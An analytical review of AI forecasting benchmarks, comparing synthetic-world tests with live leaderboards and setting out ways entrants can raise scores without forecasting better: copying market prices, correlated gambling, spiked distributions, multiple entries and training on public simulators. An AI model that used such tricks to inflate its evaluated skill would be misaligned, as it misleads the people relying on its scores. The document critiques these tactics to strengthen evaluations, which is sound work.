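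Skill at ordinary forecasting did not guarantee skill at these questions. GLM-5.3 made the best numerical forecasts of the eleven models but was among the weaker ones at predicting the direction of an effect. Opus 5 was best at predicting both the direction and size of effects. Some models improved when they had to set out intermediate steps. GPT-5.6 Sol gained most from writing its own small simulator of the game and running it 50 times, although the researchers tested this on only 30 moments. Weaker models gained less from structured reasoning.

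### Do stronger models forecast worse when it matters most?

In May 2026, *Is Capability a Liability?* reported that more capable models make worse forecasts on some important problems. Nick Merrill, Jaeho Lee and Ezra Karger wrote that paper and, with a fourth author, the November paper on ForecastBench-Sim, which found that more capable models generally forecast better. The November paper does not cite the earlier one, so readers have to compare the two to see why their findings differ.

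| Test | Score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| May, FreeCiv yes/no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| May, FreeCiv numerical questions, longest horizon | CRPS | −0.42 |
| May, synthetic epidemics that suddenly decline | CRPS | −0.62 |
| November, FreeCiv yes/no questions (5% to 95%) | Excess Brier | +0.18 |
| November, FreeCiv numerical questions | Excess CRPS | +0.59 |
| November, Starsim epidemics without vaccination | Excess CRPS | +0.75 |
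| November, Micropolis tail questions | Excess bits | +0.75 |

A positive number means that more capable models did better.

In the May paper, the choice of score explains the reversal. Suppose an epidemic stands at 1,000 cases a day, and two forecasters both give an 80% chance that it will be higher in a month. One puts the 90th percentile at 5,000 cases and the other at 50,000. The epidemic then collapses to 200. Both get a Brier score of 0.64 on the yes/no question, which scores only the probability they gave to a single threshold being passed. The score for the 90th percentile deducts 0.1 points for each case by which a forecast is too high, so the first forecaster loses 480 points and the second loses 4,980.

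The May paper found this pattern in stronger models. They recognized fast growth and raised their upper percentiles to follow it, while their lower percentiles stayed close to those of weaker models. When growth broke off, the high percentiles produced very large errors. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices in Brazil during the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but still extrapolated the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

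An experiment with Llama 3.1 suggests that training matters as well as size. It compared raw models with versions trained further to follow instructions. On artificial series that grew rapidly and then crashed, the further training made the long-range error at least ten times as large in 41% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. It never did so on series that grew steadily without a crash.

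Much of this evidence comes from situations in which growth stopped, which favors forecasters who expect it to stop. The researchers chose Covid-19 outbreaks, the US housing bubble and episodes of hyperinflation because they knew that growth had ended in each, and they made their synthetic epidemics decline after an intervention that the models could not foresee. If cases in the earlier example had risen to 40,000 instead, the cautious forecaster would have lost 31,500 points on the 90th percentile and the bold one only 1,000. The researchers acknowledge that these examples can't show how often models fail this way in practice.

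They did include a control, in which series grew in a straight line and then crashed. The more capable models did better on it, with a correlation of +0.61, so a crash alone does not produce the reversal. But the control doesn't remove the selection, because growth in the synthetic epidemics always ended. Extrapolating too far causes a small error when growth is linear, but can cause a very large one when growth is exponential.

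The FreeCiv result is stronger evidence because the researchers did not choose games in which growth had collapsed, but the estimate is less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The effect appeared for treasuries, territory, population and number of cities, all of which can fall sharply, but not for technology or overall score. When the measures were analyzed separately, only the result for treasuries was statistically significant.

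This probably explains much of the difference from November, when numerical forecasts of the same game improved with capability at every horizon. Both results used CRPS, so the score can't be the reason, but the questions were different. Of the 300 numerical questions in November, 45 were about a civilization's future population, territory or number of cities, and none were about its treasury. Most of the others were about counts of things that accumulate, such as technologies, wonders and captured cities. The November group also included newer and more capable models, and its scores were averages across 1,000 futures.

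The epidemic results differ for a similar reason. In May, the models saw the rising part of a curve as a list of unlabeled numbers. In November, the report gave the type of disease model, the infection rate, the population and the length of the illness, so a capable AI model could work out when the outbreak would run short of people to infect. When the May researchers told models what the numbers represented, the correlation for Covid-19 changed from −0.49 to +0.39, but the correlation for hyperinflation did not improve.

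The papers still disagree about the typical error. The May paper attributes it to upper percentiles that were too high, but Lee and colleagues found in November that they were too low. At the longest horizon, FreeCiv outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time, when they should do so at most 25% of the time. The two papers conflict in the same way over historical measles outbreaks. Both findings can be true if most forecasts are somewhat too low and a few are enormously too high, because the November figure measures how often forecasts miss, while CRPS depends on how far they miss. But enormous overshoots would then be the exception, whereas the May paper describes them as typical of routine cases.

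The title of the May paper therefore claims too much. On yes/no questions about rare events, stronger models did better in Micropolis, and probably no worse in FreeCiv. The May results are still a reason to be cautious about long-range numerical forecasts of things that grow fast and may collapse, especially when the model has little information about what it is forecasting. Asking the November models the May questions, including those about treasuries, and scoring the answers over 1,000 replays would show whether the problem remains once luck and the choice of cases no longer affect the results.

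## Does skill in a synthetic world carry over to the real one?

Most people who look up a model's score in a synthetic world want to know how well the model would forecast real events. Three kinds of validity bear on this and are easy to confuse. Ecological validity is how closely the test matches the real work. Predictive validity is how well scores on the test predict results elsewhere, such as in a live tournament. Construct validity is whether the test measures the skill it is meant to.

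A test can have one of these without the others. A mathematics exam would probably rank AI models in much the same order as a forecasting tournament, because strong models tend to be good at both. The exam would then have predictive validity, although it contains no forecasting. A live test with 20 questions about next month's news closely resembles an analyst's work, but luck would affect the ranking so much that the test would predict little.

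Scores in a synthetic world may match scores on real forecasting because both use the same skill, or only because both depend on general ability. The difference matters most once developers start training for the synthetic test. If the skill is the same, training that raises the synthetic score should improve real forecasts too. Otherwise, a developer could raise the synthetic score without improving real forecasts.

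### Agreement with live rankings

Lee and colleagues compared their simulations with three live tests. They first combined each model's nine excess scores (three from Micropolis, four from FreeCiv and two from Starsim) into a single measure of skill. Because the scores have different units, they fitted this equation to the logarithms:

log(excess score) = difficulty of the question set − model's skill + remainder

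GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had the highest skill, at 0.42, and Qwen3.5 Flash had the lowest, at −0.46. This gap means the best models' excess scores were typically about 40% of the worst model's.

The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. The measure of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index.

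| Live test | Models in common | Simulated skill and live score | General ability and live score | Simulated skill and live score, adjusted for general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.90 (0.71 to 0.96) | 0.89 | 0.59 (−0.04 to 0.88) |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.00) | 0.74 | 0.67 (−0.47 to 1.00) |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 (−0.22 to 0.81) | 0.62 | −0.25 (−0.70 to 0.49) |

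The correlation of 0.90 with FutureEval is good evidence of predictive validity. A few hours of simulation could give a developer nearly the same rough ranking of models as months of live questions. But the general index does almost as well, at 0.89, without any simulation. The 18 models also vary widely in ability, from DeepSeek V3 to Claude Fable, and almost any demanding test would separate those two. A forecasting test is most useful for choosing between models of similar general ability, and the correlation is weak evidence that the simulations can do that.

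The Prophet Arena figure is based on nine models, the most capable of which is GPT-5. It could easily change if newer models were added.

The weak correlation with ForecastBench is harder to interpret, because its interval runs from mildly negative to strongly positive. The 17 models' ForecastBench scores lie between 54.6 and 61.1, on a scale where an uninformed guess scores 50, and 14 of them are within 3.5 points of one another, so small errors can change the models' ranking. Six of the eight models with the highest general ability have no ForecastBench score, which narrows the range further.

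Two small models account for much of the disagreement. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano rank fourth and sixth of the 17 in the simulations, but last and second to last on ForecastBench. Without them, the correlation rises from 0.37 to about 0.69. Removing cases that don't fit after seeing the results is a bad way to estimate a correlation, but such a large change shows that 17 models are too few to estimate it precisely.

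Still, ForecastBench seems to differ from the other live tests. On the 14 models that both FutureEval and ForecastBench cover, simulated skill correlates at 0.85 with FutureEval and 0.46 with ForecastBench, and the 95% interval for the difference (0.03 to 0.79) just excludes zero. The live tests' results don't fully agree with each other either, so no synthetic test could match all three closely. ForecastBench correlates at 0.77 with FutureEval and 0.60 with Prophet Arena, while FutureEval and Prophet Arena correlate at 0.86.

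An earlier comparison by Lee and colleagues, from June 2026, used more models and also found moderate agreement. Across 30 models, performance on yes/no forecasts in FreeCiv had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was highest for the near future, at 0.63 for questions about turn 90. It fell to 0.17 for turn 210 and recovered to 0.48 for turn 270.

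### How much of the agreement is general ability

The last column of the table comes from a partial correlation, which estimates how far two scores agree among models of equal general ability:

partial correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between simulated skill and the live score, a is simulated skill's correlation with general ability, and b is the live score's correlation with general ability. For the 17 models on ForecastBench, a is 0.79 and b is 0.62. If general ability were all the two tests had in common, r would be about 0.79 × 0.62, or 0.49. The actual r is lower, at 0.37, so the partial correlation is negative.

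On FutureEval, the agreement is stronger than general ability alone would produce, with a correlation of 0.59 remaining after adjusting for the general index. The interval only just includes zero, so this is a hint that the simulations measure something about forecasting that the index misses. Even a clearly positive correlation would not prove this, because the index is an imperfect estimate of general ability. Adjusting for it leaves some general ability in both scores, which can produce a correlation by itself. The Prophet Arena correlation is higher, at 0.67, but its interval runs from −0.47 to 1.00, so it rules out very little.

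Lee and colleagues also checked whether skill carries over from one simulator to another. The correlation is 0.82 between Micropolis and FreeCiv, 0.76 between Micropolis and Starsim, and 0.68 between FreeCiv and Starsim. After adjustment for general ability, these fall to 0.43, 0.24 and 0.14, and all three intervals include zero. When the researchers split the worlds into two random halves and ranked the models on each, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.94, so the choice of worlds probably doesn't explain the low adjusted correlations.

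If a distinct forecasting skill carried over from a simulated war to a real one, some of it should also carry over to a simulated city or epidemic. The data are consistent with such a skill but don't establish it. Skill in FreeCiv might still carry over to real wars and not to a simulated epidemic, since real wars may have more in common with FreeCiv. A user would then need to know which simulator suits which kind of real question, and no published comparison shows that.

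### CivWorldBench's small panels

Li and colleagues make a stronger claim for CivWorldBench, that its overall score can stand in for a measure of real-world forecasting. This score averages a model's completion percentages for forecasts, hidden traits and rules, and interventions. The table below shows how it correlates with scores on live leaderboards. The last column covers only models that also have a score on a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and shows how well the overall score and the index each track the live scores.

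| Live leaderboard | Models | Correlation with CivWorldBench | Range when one model is left out | CivWorldBench against the general index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, tournament | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.46 to 1.00 | 0.86 to 0.88 against 0.99 (4 models) |
| ForecastBench, preliminary | 5 | 0.93 | 0.92 to 0.99 | 0.92 against 0.96 (4 models) |
| FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.95 against 0.99 (5 models) |
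| Prophet Arena | 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.91 | 0.51 against −0.65 (3 models) |

Four models can be arranged in only 24 orders, so even a perfect match would have a p-value of 0.083 and miss the usual standard of significance. The FutureEval correlation depends on the choice of models, though it looks much firmer. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 score between 12.9 and 15.8 on FutureEval, while Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 5.8 and gpt-oss-120b scores −0.3. CivWorldBench also puts those two far below the other three. Any test that does so will correlate highly with FutureEval, even if it can't rank the three strong models. Sol and Kimi K3 tie on FutureEval, but Sol leads by nearly six points on CivWorldBench.

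When Li and colleagues pooled the four panels, which contain ten different models, the correlation was 0.73 (p = 0.009), so the association is probably real. Their argument that it reflects forecasting in particular is weaker. They point out that CivWorldBench correlates more strongly with the live leaderboards (0.79 to 0.95) than with the general index (0.76). But someone choosing a stand-in for live tests needs to know which measure predicts live scores better. The last column shows that the general index is the better predictor on three of the four leaderboards, and the exception has only three models.

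### An error found in both FreeCiv and measles records

Besides correlating whole rankings, Lee and colleagues looked for a specific mistake that models make in both simulated and real forecasts. In FreeCiv, the models set their upper percentiles too low. At the longest horizon, 56% of outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have been. They then gave 28 models weekly measles counts from US states for seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts twenty weeks ahead, 82% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile, and every model erred in the same direction.

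Memory is an unlikely explanation for this error. The measles records are old and public, so models may have seen them in training, but a model that remembered a large outbreak would have predicted more cases, and these forecasts were too low. The main prompts also showed only a list of numbers, without naming the disease or the place. In a smaller test, adding those labels made the problem slightly worse, raising the share of outcomes above the forecasts' 75th percentile from 86% to 92%.

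A more serious problem is how the researchers chose the cases. They kept only outbreaks that reached a certain size, and used the record of the whole season to place each forecast date before the peak. Suppose one season in four brings a large outbreak, and a calibrated forecaster sets the 75th percentile just below the size of a large outbreak. Over all seasons, outcomes exceed it 25% of the time, as they should. Among only the seasons with large outbreaks, outcomes exceed it every time. Some of the 82% may therefore come from the selection, and a simple statistical forecast of the same outbreaks would have helped show how much.

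The researchers instead drew FreeCiv's questions at random from those with a typical outcome above zero and some variation between replays. The models may have gone wrong there because they did not expect most quantities to grow so much after turn 60. The same kind of error could therefore have different causes in the two settings.

The measles and FreeCiv results also differ in how they change with the forecast horizon. In the measles data, the share of outcomes above the forecast's 75th percentile rose from 60% at two weeks to 85% at 12 weeks, then stayed above 80%. In FreeCiv, it peaked at 69% at 60 turns and then declined. FreeCiv forecasts of how many wonders all the civilizations would build were too high at the longest horizon, with only 8% of outcomes above the 75th percentile.

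Lee and colleagues had expected a different error, lower percentiles that were too high, and found this one while checking other percentiles. They describe the error as shared but do not claim a shared cause. A stronger test would use the simulations to predict which models will make the largest errors on real data, then check that prediction on seasons not chosen for their size.

An even more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on simulated worlds and compare its forecasts on live questions with those of a copy without that training. Lee and colleagues propose such training because a simulator can supply any number of questions with known probabilities, but they write that its effect on real forecasts remains to be tested.

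### What the simulations leave out

FreeCiv's civilizations follow programmed rules, and the June paper warns that skill at forecasting them may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents. A real government can bluff, learn from its last war, or change its plans because it knows what others expect. The other two simulators involve even less strategy. Micropolis has no mayor. People in Starsim make about six contacts a day however fast the disease spreads, whereas people in a real epidemic may stay at home.

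None of the models can search for news, a restriction meant to keep differences in search from affecting the scores. But searching is a large part of real forecasting. Without search, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster did worse in its small live test than always forecasting 50% would have.

We can't tell from the correlations with live tests whether this omission matters. Prophet Arena gives every model the same news, and the FutureEval bots that Li and colleagues matched with their own models all used one news service, AskNews. We therefore also learn little from these live tests about which model is best at finding evidence. The synthetic tests might agree less well with a tournament in which each system does its own research.

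The reports are also unusually tidy, whereas an analyst of a real war reads late, contradictory and sometimes deliberately false accounts. CivWorldBench's restricted version shows only what one civilization can see, so its evidence is incomplete but still accurate. A tester could add rumors and propaganda to a simulated report and measure how well models discount them. That is hard to measure with real news because the truth may stay unknown for years.

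Another check would be to compare superforecasters with other people in a synthetic world. If the superforecasters did much better, that would suggest the task draws on the skill they show in real forecasting. So far the only test with people is a ten-person pilot in the June paper, in which the average of the participants' forecasts did slightly worse than spreading the probability evenly across the possible outcomes.

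That average scored 0.154, better than the participants' mean individual score of 0.171. With this kind of score, the average of several forecasts can never score worse than the forecasters' mean score, so the improvement is not evidence of collective insight. The pilot also can't show that the task is unfair to people, because the participants were few, had no record as forecasters and had to read long reports on an unfamiliar game. Nobody yet knows how well a skilled human forecaster would do.

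### Simulated towns and factories as tests of people

Psychologists have debated similar questions about people for decades. In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. An experiment that gives hundreds of volunteers one artificial task supports conclusions about how people in general perform that task, but not about how they perform others.

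In the 1970s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began studying how people handle complex problems in computer simulations, which became known as microworlds. In one of the first, the participant played the mayor of a small town. According to *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, a later one called Tailorshop probably became the most widely used. It simulates a shirt factory with 24 variables. The participant sets prices, wages and staff numbers month by month, discovers how these affect sales and motivation, and tries to leave the company better off after a year.

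Researchers designed microworlds to bring the demands of real problems into the laboratory. Early studies found almost no relation between success in them and intelligence test scores, and some researchers concluded that microworlds measured an ability that intelligence tests missed. Alternatively, a single run of a single simulation may have been too unreliable to correlate with anything. But a 2015 meta-analysis by Stadler and colleagues found an average correlation with intelligence of about 0.43.

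In *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, 137 students ran the Tailorshop factory twice. Reasoning ability and prior knowledge both predicted how well they did, and the paper found too little evidence to treat complex problem solving as a separate ability. Similarly, general ability and knowledge of the game explain much of the difference in how well AI models forecast Micropolis, and there is little evidence of a distinct forecasting skill.

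The paper discusses its results in terms of a principle named after Brunswik, that two measures correlate best when they are equally broad. A broad intelligence test may correlate weakly with results from one run of one simulated factory, even if the underlying abilities are closely related. ForecastBench-Sim's results fit this principle, since its nine separate scores correlate with the general index at 0.18 to 0.82, while the combined score, which covers more kinds of question and averages out some of the luck, reaches 0.86. Scores from one game should therefore correlate less with scores from a live tournament on hundreds of subjects than scores from many different simulators would.

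Psychologists also disagreed about whether to make microworlds simpler. In a study of German university students, Greiff and colleagues compared Tailorshop with three tests built from several small systems and argued that the simpler tests were more valid. *When Less Is Less*, written by researchers who had worked on both kinds of test, replied that the evidence linking the simpler tests to life outside the laboratory was mostly correlations with school grades. Greiff's side replied in *Sometimes More is Too Much* that people had judged the rival methods more by opinion and conceptual argument than by evidence. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* later argued that the demand for reliable scores had pushed the field toward simple tasks and made it doubtful that the tests still measured complex problem solving.

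Designers of synthetic worlds face the same temptation. Scores from Starsim and Micropolis track general ability well, but scores on FreeCiv's ordinary yes/no questions hardly do (0.18). A tester who kept only what tracks general ability would keep Starsim and Micropolis and drop those FreeCiv questions, even though FreeCiv is the only one of the three simulators with rivals that react to one another.

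Researchers have also tested people on Civilization, the commercial series on which FreeCiv is modeled. *Do Good Gamers Make Good Students?*, by Simons, Weinmann and colleagues, describes multiplayer games among forty business students but has no data on how the students later did in their jobs. *Good gamers, good managers?* (2020) reports that students with high scores in the game did better than low scorers on problem-solving and on organizing and planning in a series of assessment exercises. This suggests the game draws on abilities that managers need. However, the exercises were also simulations of work, the sample was small, and the students played the game rather than forecasting what would happen in it.

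### Live questions are a selected sample too

Brunswik's standard applies equally to tests that use real events. Live questions have real outcomes, but they may still be unlike the questions a government or company needs to answer. Testers need questions that someone has written and that will have a clear answer within a reasonable time, and many important questions fail at least one of these conditions.

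For example, Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a market price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so traders already considered the answer nearly certain. If an event's true probability is 97%, a forecaster who says 95% has an excess Brier score of only 0.0004, so good forecasters are almost impossible to tell apart on such a question. It mainly separates good forecasters from those who are far too doubtful, such as one who says 70% and has an excess of 0.073.

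Much of what analysts are asked has an almost certain answer, so such questions can belong in a realistic test, but nobody has shown that they should make up half of it. The selection of topics is equally accidental. It depends on what interests the users of four forecasting and betting sites, and on which statistics five data sources publish. These sources include Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia, and the databases of conflicts and economic statistics.

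Forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known, which also favors short-range questions. The superforecasters' set from July 2024 contained 90 market questions, and two years later only 57 had resolved. Their market score leaves out the other 33, which presumably include most of those with the latest deadlines. FutureEval avoids this gap by asking few long-range questions. All the questions in its spring 2026 tournament resolved within about five months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

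Live tests also don't show what would have happened under policies that nobody adopted, but a simulator can show this for its own simplified world. In this respect, a synthetic test can be closer to a ministry's work than a live tournament is, even though its cities and wars are invented.

The most useful comparison would start from a particular user's needs. A ministry, for example, could collect the questions its analysts faced over the past few years and count how many concerned the next month or the next decade, how many involved a choice between policies, and how often the evidence was unreliable. It could then give several models new questions in the same proportions, wait for the questions that can resolve to do so, and check whether a live leaderboard, a synthetic world or a general index had best predicted which models did well.

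## Scoring well without forecasting well

A high rank on a forecasting leaderboard can bring prize money and customers, so developers have a reason to raise their scores even in ways that don't improve their forecasts. Most of these methods break no rule, and a few are sensible for a forecaster to use, but they can lead readers to credit a system with an ability it doesn't have.

### Copying the market price

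On ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, entrants receive each market question with its market price from the day the organizers drew up the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 did little more than repeat this price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, half of them were within 0.5 percentage points of the price, and 26 of 122 matched it exactly. Repeating the price was enough to make GPT-4.5 the best model on market questions in October 2025, ahead of newer models.

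Dominus worked out in August 2026 what an entrant would score by submitting the given price every time. ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the entrant's, using the price on the day forecasts are due, and then adds back the market's average of 0.0769. The price from ten days earlier is slightly less accurate, by 0.0076. A pure copier would therefore have an adjusted score of 0.0845, which converts to the Brier Index as follows:

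100 × (1 − √0.0845) = 70.9

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| A copier of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| A copier of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

When ForecastBench's own models weren't shown the market price, they did little better than they would have by always answering 50%. Seeing the price raised their scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher still by submitting it unchanged. An entry that only copied the price would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard.

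Dominus also tested which of 527 entries differed from the market by more than luck would explain. At the usual 5% standard, about 26 of them would seem to differ even if all had the market's skill. Dominus therefore used a correction that limits false alarms to about 5% of the significant results. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

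Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown. But the test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date, and the prompts contained only an older price. An entry that copied the older price exactly would tend to lose this comparison. So the 442 probably include some entries that did about as well as the price in their prompt, and an entry could have beaten that price without passing the test.

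Two entries beat the market before the correction, Cassi's system by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two can fairly be tested on their own because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the organizers chose as their human standard in 2024, before the questions resolved. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out in July, when announcing likely parity, for its high score on largely the same questions.

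Forecasts can closely match market prices without being copied from them. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices. A skilled forecaster who never looked at a market would also often agree with it, especially since traders considered half of these questions nearly settled. Other systems may search the web and find the current price, or the news behind it. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so the forecasts alone don't show which of these happened. The evidence of copying is stronger for GPT-4.5, which had no access to news and often matched figures that were ten days old.

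Using the market price is also legitimate. The superforecasters had it too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. An analyst who ignored a good market would be doing the job badly. But a score that mostly reflects the market's accuracy is poor evidence of how well the system would forecast a question without a betting market.

The institute's main countermeasure is its baseline leaderboard, where models get neither prices nor search tools. The best scores on market questions improved by 0.036 a year there, compared with 0.015 on the tournament board, where copying probably hid some of the progress. The baseline approach doesn't work for systems that can search, since they can look up the price themselves. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the board. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the price and measuring only how much it improves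 on that price, which ForecastBench's adjusted market score nearly does already. Dominus also wants the copier's score marked on the leaderboard, so that readers can see which entries improved on the price.

### The Federal Reserve test

A forecaster that copies a market can match its accuracy but not beat it. In the Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, the AI system only matched the market, and its explanations, quoted by Good Judgment, suggest that it relied on market forecasts. Before the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it had named Polymarket and a tool based on futures prices as its starting points. These statements are better evidence that it depended on the market than similarity between their forecasts would be, although a model's explanation may not describe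 how it reached its number.

The superforecasters' results suggest there was room to do better. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market* cites the newspaper's finding that the superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. An earlier article, which the company excerpts in *'Superforecasters' tend to beat the market*, reported that they were also ahead in 2023.

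The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the comparison with AI covers little more than a dozen decisions. Good Judgment nevertheless argues that a system anchored to market trackers has to move when the market moves. But a system can start from the market price and still give a different forecast. Cassi's system must have done this or something equivalent to score better than the market on ForecastBench.

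### Gambling for rank

Imagine ten yes/no questions that all depend on one event with even odds, such as a close election, so that either all ten answers are yes or all ten are no. An honest forecaster answers 50% every time and scores 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler answers 90% every time and scores 0.01 if the answers are yes and 0.81 if they are no. The gambler's expected score is:

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41

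That is much worse than 0.25, but the gambler beats all the honest forecasters half the time. If a second gambler answers 10% every time, one of the two gamblers always wins.

The Brier score still penalizes gambling on average, but in this example the Brier Index does not. Without the difficulty adjustment, the gambler's index is either 90 or 10, which averages 50, and the honest forecaster's is always 50. In reply to a reader, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the index is not a proper score, but said that this does not affect its ranking. For any given set of results, the index does rank entries in the same order as the Brier score, but an entrant who wanted a high expected index would lose nothing by gambling here.

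Gambling on one event can improve a forecaster's score even when that event only partly determines the answers. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether each coin in a series will land heads with probability two thirds or one third. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who guesses that the coins favor heads and always answers two thirds expects a score of 0.22 if the guess is right and 0.33 if it is wrong. If some forecasters guess each way, those who guess right will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster over a long series.

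Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had deliberately tried to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer, and had considered how many competitors were likely to give similar answers. It is unclear whether AI systems gamble in this way, since their forecasts are often inconsistent with one another. But if many models with different biases enter a tournament, the winner may be the one whose bias suited that season's events.

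Asking more questions about the same few months does little to solve this. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own major events. Over three such periods, the gambler in the first example would have to guess all three events correctly to beat an honest forecaster overall, a chance of one in eight. Over ten periods, the gambler's chance of beating the honest forecaster is about 5%. But this protection weakens when many gamblers compete. If 20 of them guess independently over ten periods, the chance that at least one beats the honest forecaster is about two in three.

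Metaculus chooses its bot team using questions that the Pros did not answer, but those questions cover the same months as the shared ones, so a bot that took a gamble on an election and was right could score well on both sets. Using the team's median forecast protects better against this on yes/no questions, because one bot's extreme forecast hardly moves the median.

The ranking of individual bots has no such protection. In spring 2026 the winner averaged 18.9 points per question (95% interval 15.2 to 22.6), and the tenth-place bot averaged 13.9 (9.2 to 18.6). Metaculus concluded that none of the top ten clearly stood out. Metaculus ranks bots by total points, which discourages answering only a few questions in the hope of getting lucky, but not making a bet that affects many answers.

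### Spikes at the whole numbers

Metaculus found another trick on numerical questions. One question was how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a certain month, but the site had set it up as if fractions of an aircraft were possible. On questions like this, some bot makers put all their probability on whole numbers. Metaculus calls the result a porcupine distribution because its graph is a row of spikes.

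Suppose a question about aircraft deliveries has 50 possible answers, all whole numbers, and a site divides the range into 200 narrow slices. Two forecasters both give a particular number a 10% chance. The first draws a smooth curve, which spreads the 10% over four slices and leaves 2.5% in the one that contains the number. The second puts the whole 10% in that slice. If that number comes up, the second forecaster's logarithmic score is better by ln 4, or about 1.39, although both had the same belief about deliveries.

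The spikes are an honest forecast, since Airbus can't deliver half an aircraft. But people enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen, which makes spikes hard to draw, while bots send their numbers directly to the site. The trick therefore gave bots an advantage unrelated to knowledge of the aircraft industry.

Metaculus removes this advantage by converting such questions to a format that gives each whole number its own probability, but it can do so only after someone notices the problem. The bot team beat the Pros on numerical questions in spring, and any spikes that Metaculus missed would have contributed to that result.

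### Submitting many entries

A developer can also gain from luck by entering several times. Suppose luck shifts each entry's average Brier score with a standard deviation of 0.01. Among ten independent entries with equal skill, the top scorer will appear about 0.015 better than it really is, and among 100 entries about 0.025 better. Entries built on the same model tend to be lucky or unlucky together, which reduces the gain. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores would halve it.

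A developer who wants to win should therefore submit entries with conflicting forecasts. In the election example, one entry could answer 90% to every question and another 10%, and one of the two would be certain to beat every honest forecaster.

Metaculus disqualifies anyone who enters one of its competitions more than once, including through extra email addresses or devices. Its 2024 rules for bots allowed one bot per person or team, and its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one prize-eligible bot per user. Bot makers must let Metaculus inspect their code, and people may not help with the forecasts. Under the 2024 rules, adjusting a bot to do well on open questions counted as human help.

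These rules limit prizes more than places on the leaderboard. In spring, the bots Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut finished second and fifth. An inspection can reveal that two bots share code, but probably not that two people with different programs agreed to bet on opposite outcomes.

ForecastBench is more permissive. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, invited the public to enter every two weeks. One team can have several entries ranked at once, and in July 2026 three from the company Torchcast led the preliminary leaderboard. Some teams are anonymous, so a reader can't tell how many attempts a developer has made.

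The 50-day wait before an entry joins the tournament leaderboard filters out some luck. According to Dominus, the institute's analysis found that after 50 days, about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there. The institute also publishes every set of forecasts one day after the deadline, which lets outsiders look for near-duplicates and opposite bets. Having each developer name one main entry in advance would address the problem more directly, as would retesting the winners on new questions, where earlier luck wouldn't help them.

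### Training on the simulator

Synthetic worlds avoid several of these problems. They have no betting market to copy, and replays remove most of the reward for gambling. If an event's true probability is 50%, a forecast of 90% has an excess Brier score of 0.16 whether or not the event happens in any one future. A gambler can still guess at hidden facts about a particular world, such as an army's position, but organizers can reduce the effect of such guesses by using more worlds.

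The main weakness of a synthetic test is that developers may have the program that produces the answers. FreeCiv and Micropolis are public. At the speed Lee and colleagues report, one processor core could simulate a million ten-year futures of Micropolis cities in about 31 hours, and a developer could train a model on the results.

Lee and colleagues' comparison forecasts suggest how much this might help. For FreeCiv's numerical questions, they used a table of results from other games and added the changes seen in those games to the current value. The average excess score, a measure of error, was 0.070, less than a fifth of the 0.402 for the best of the 24 models. A developer could compile a similar table by running games with the settings the researchers published. The advantage would be smaller in Micropolis, because 11 of the 24 models already beat the table there.

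A developer can also score well by studying how the testers choose their questions. The main FreeCiv set spreads its yes/no questions evenly over true probabilities from 5% to 95%, so a forecaster who always answers 50% has an average excess Brier score of about 0.07, while the best of the 24 models scored 0.103. An entrant who knew the selection method could therefore have beaten every model on this set without reading the reports on the games. When the researchers added the very unlikely and very likely events, nine models did better than a constant 50%, so mixing the sets makes this shortcut less effective.

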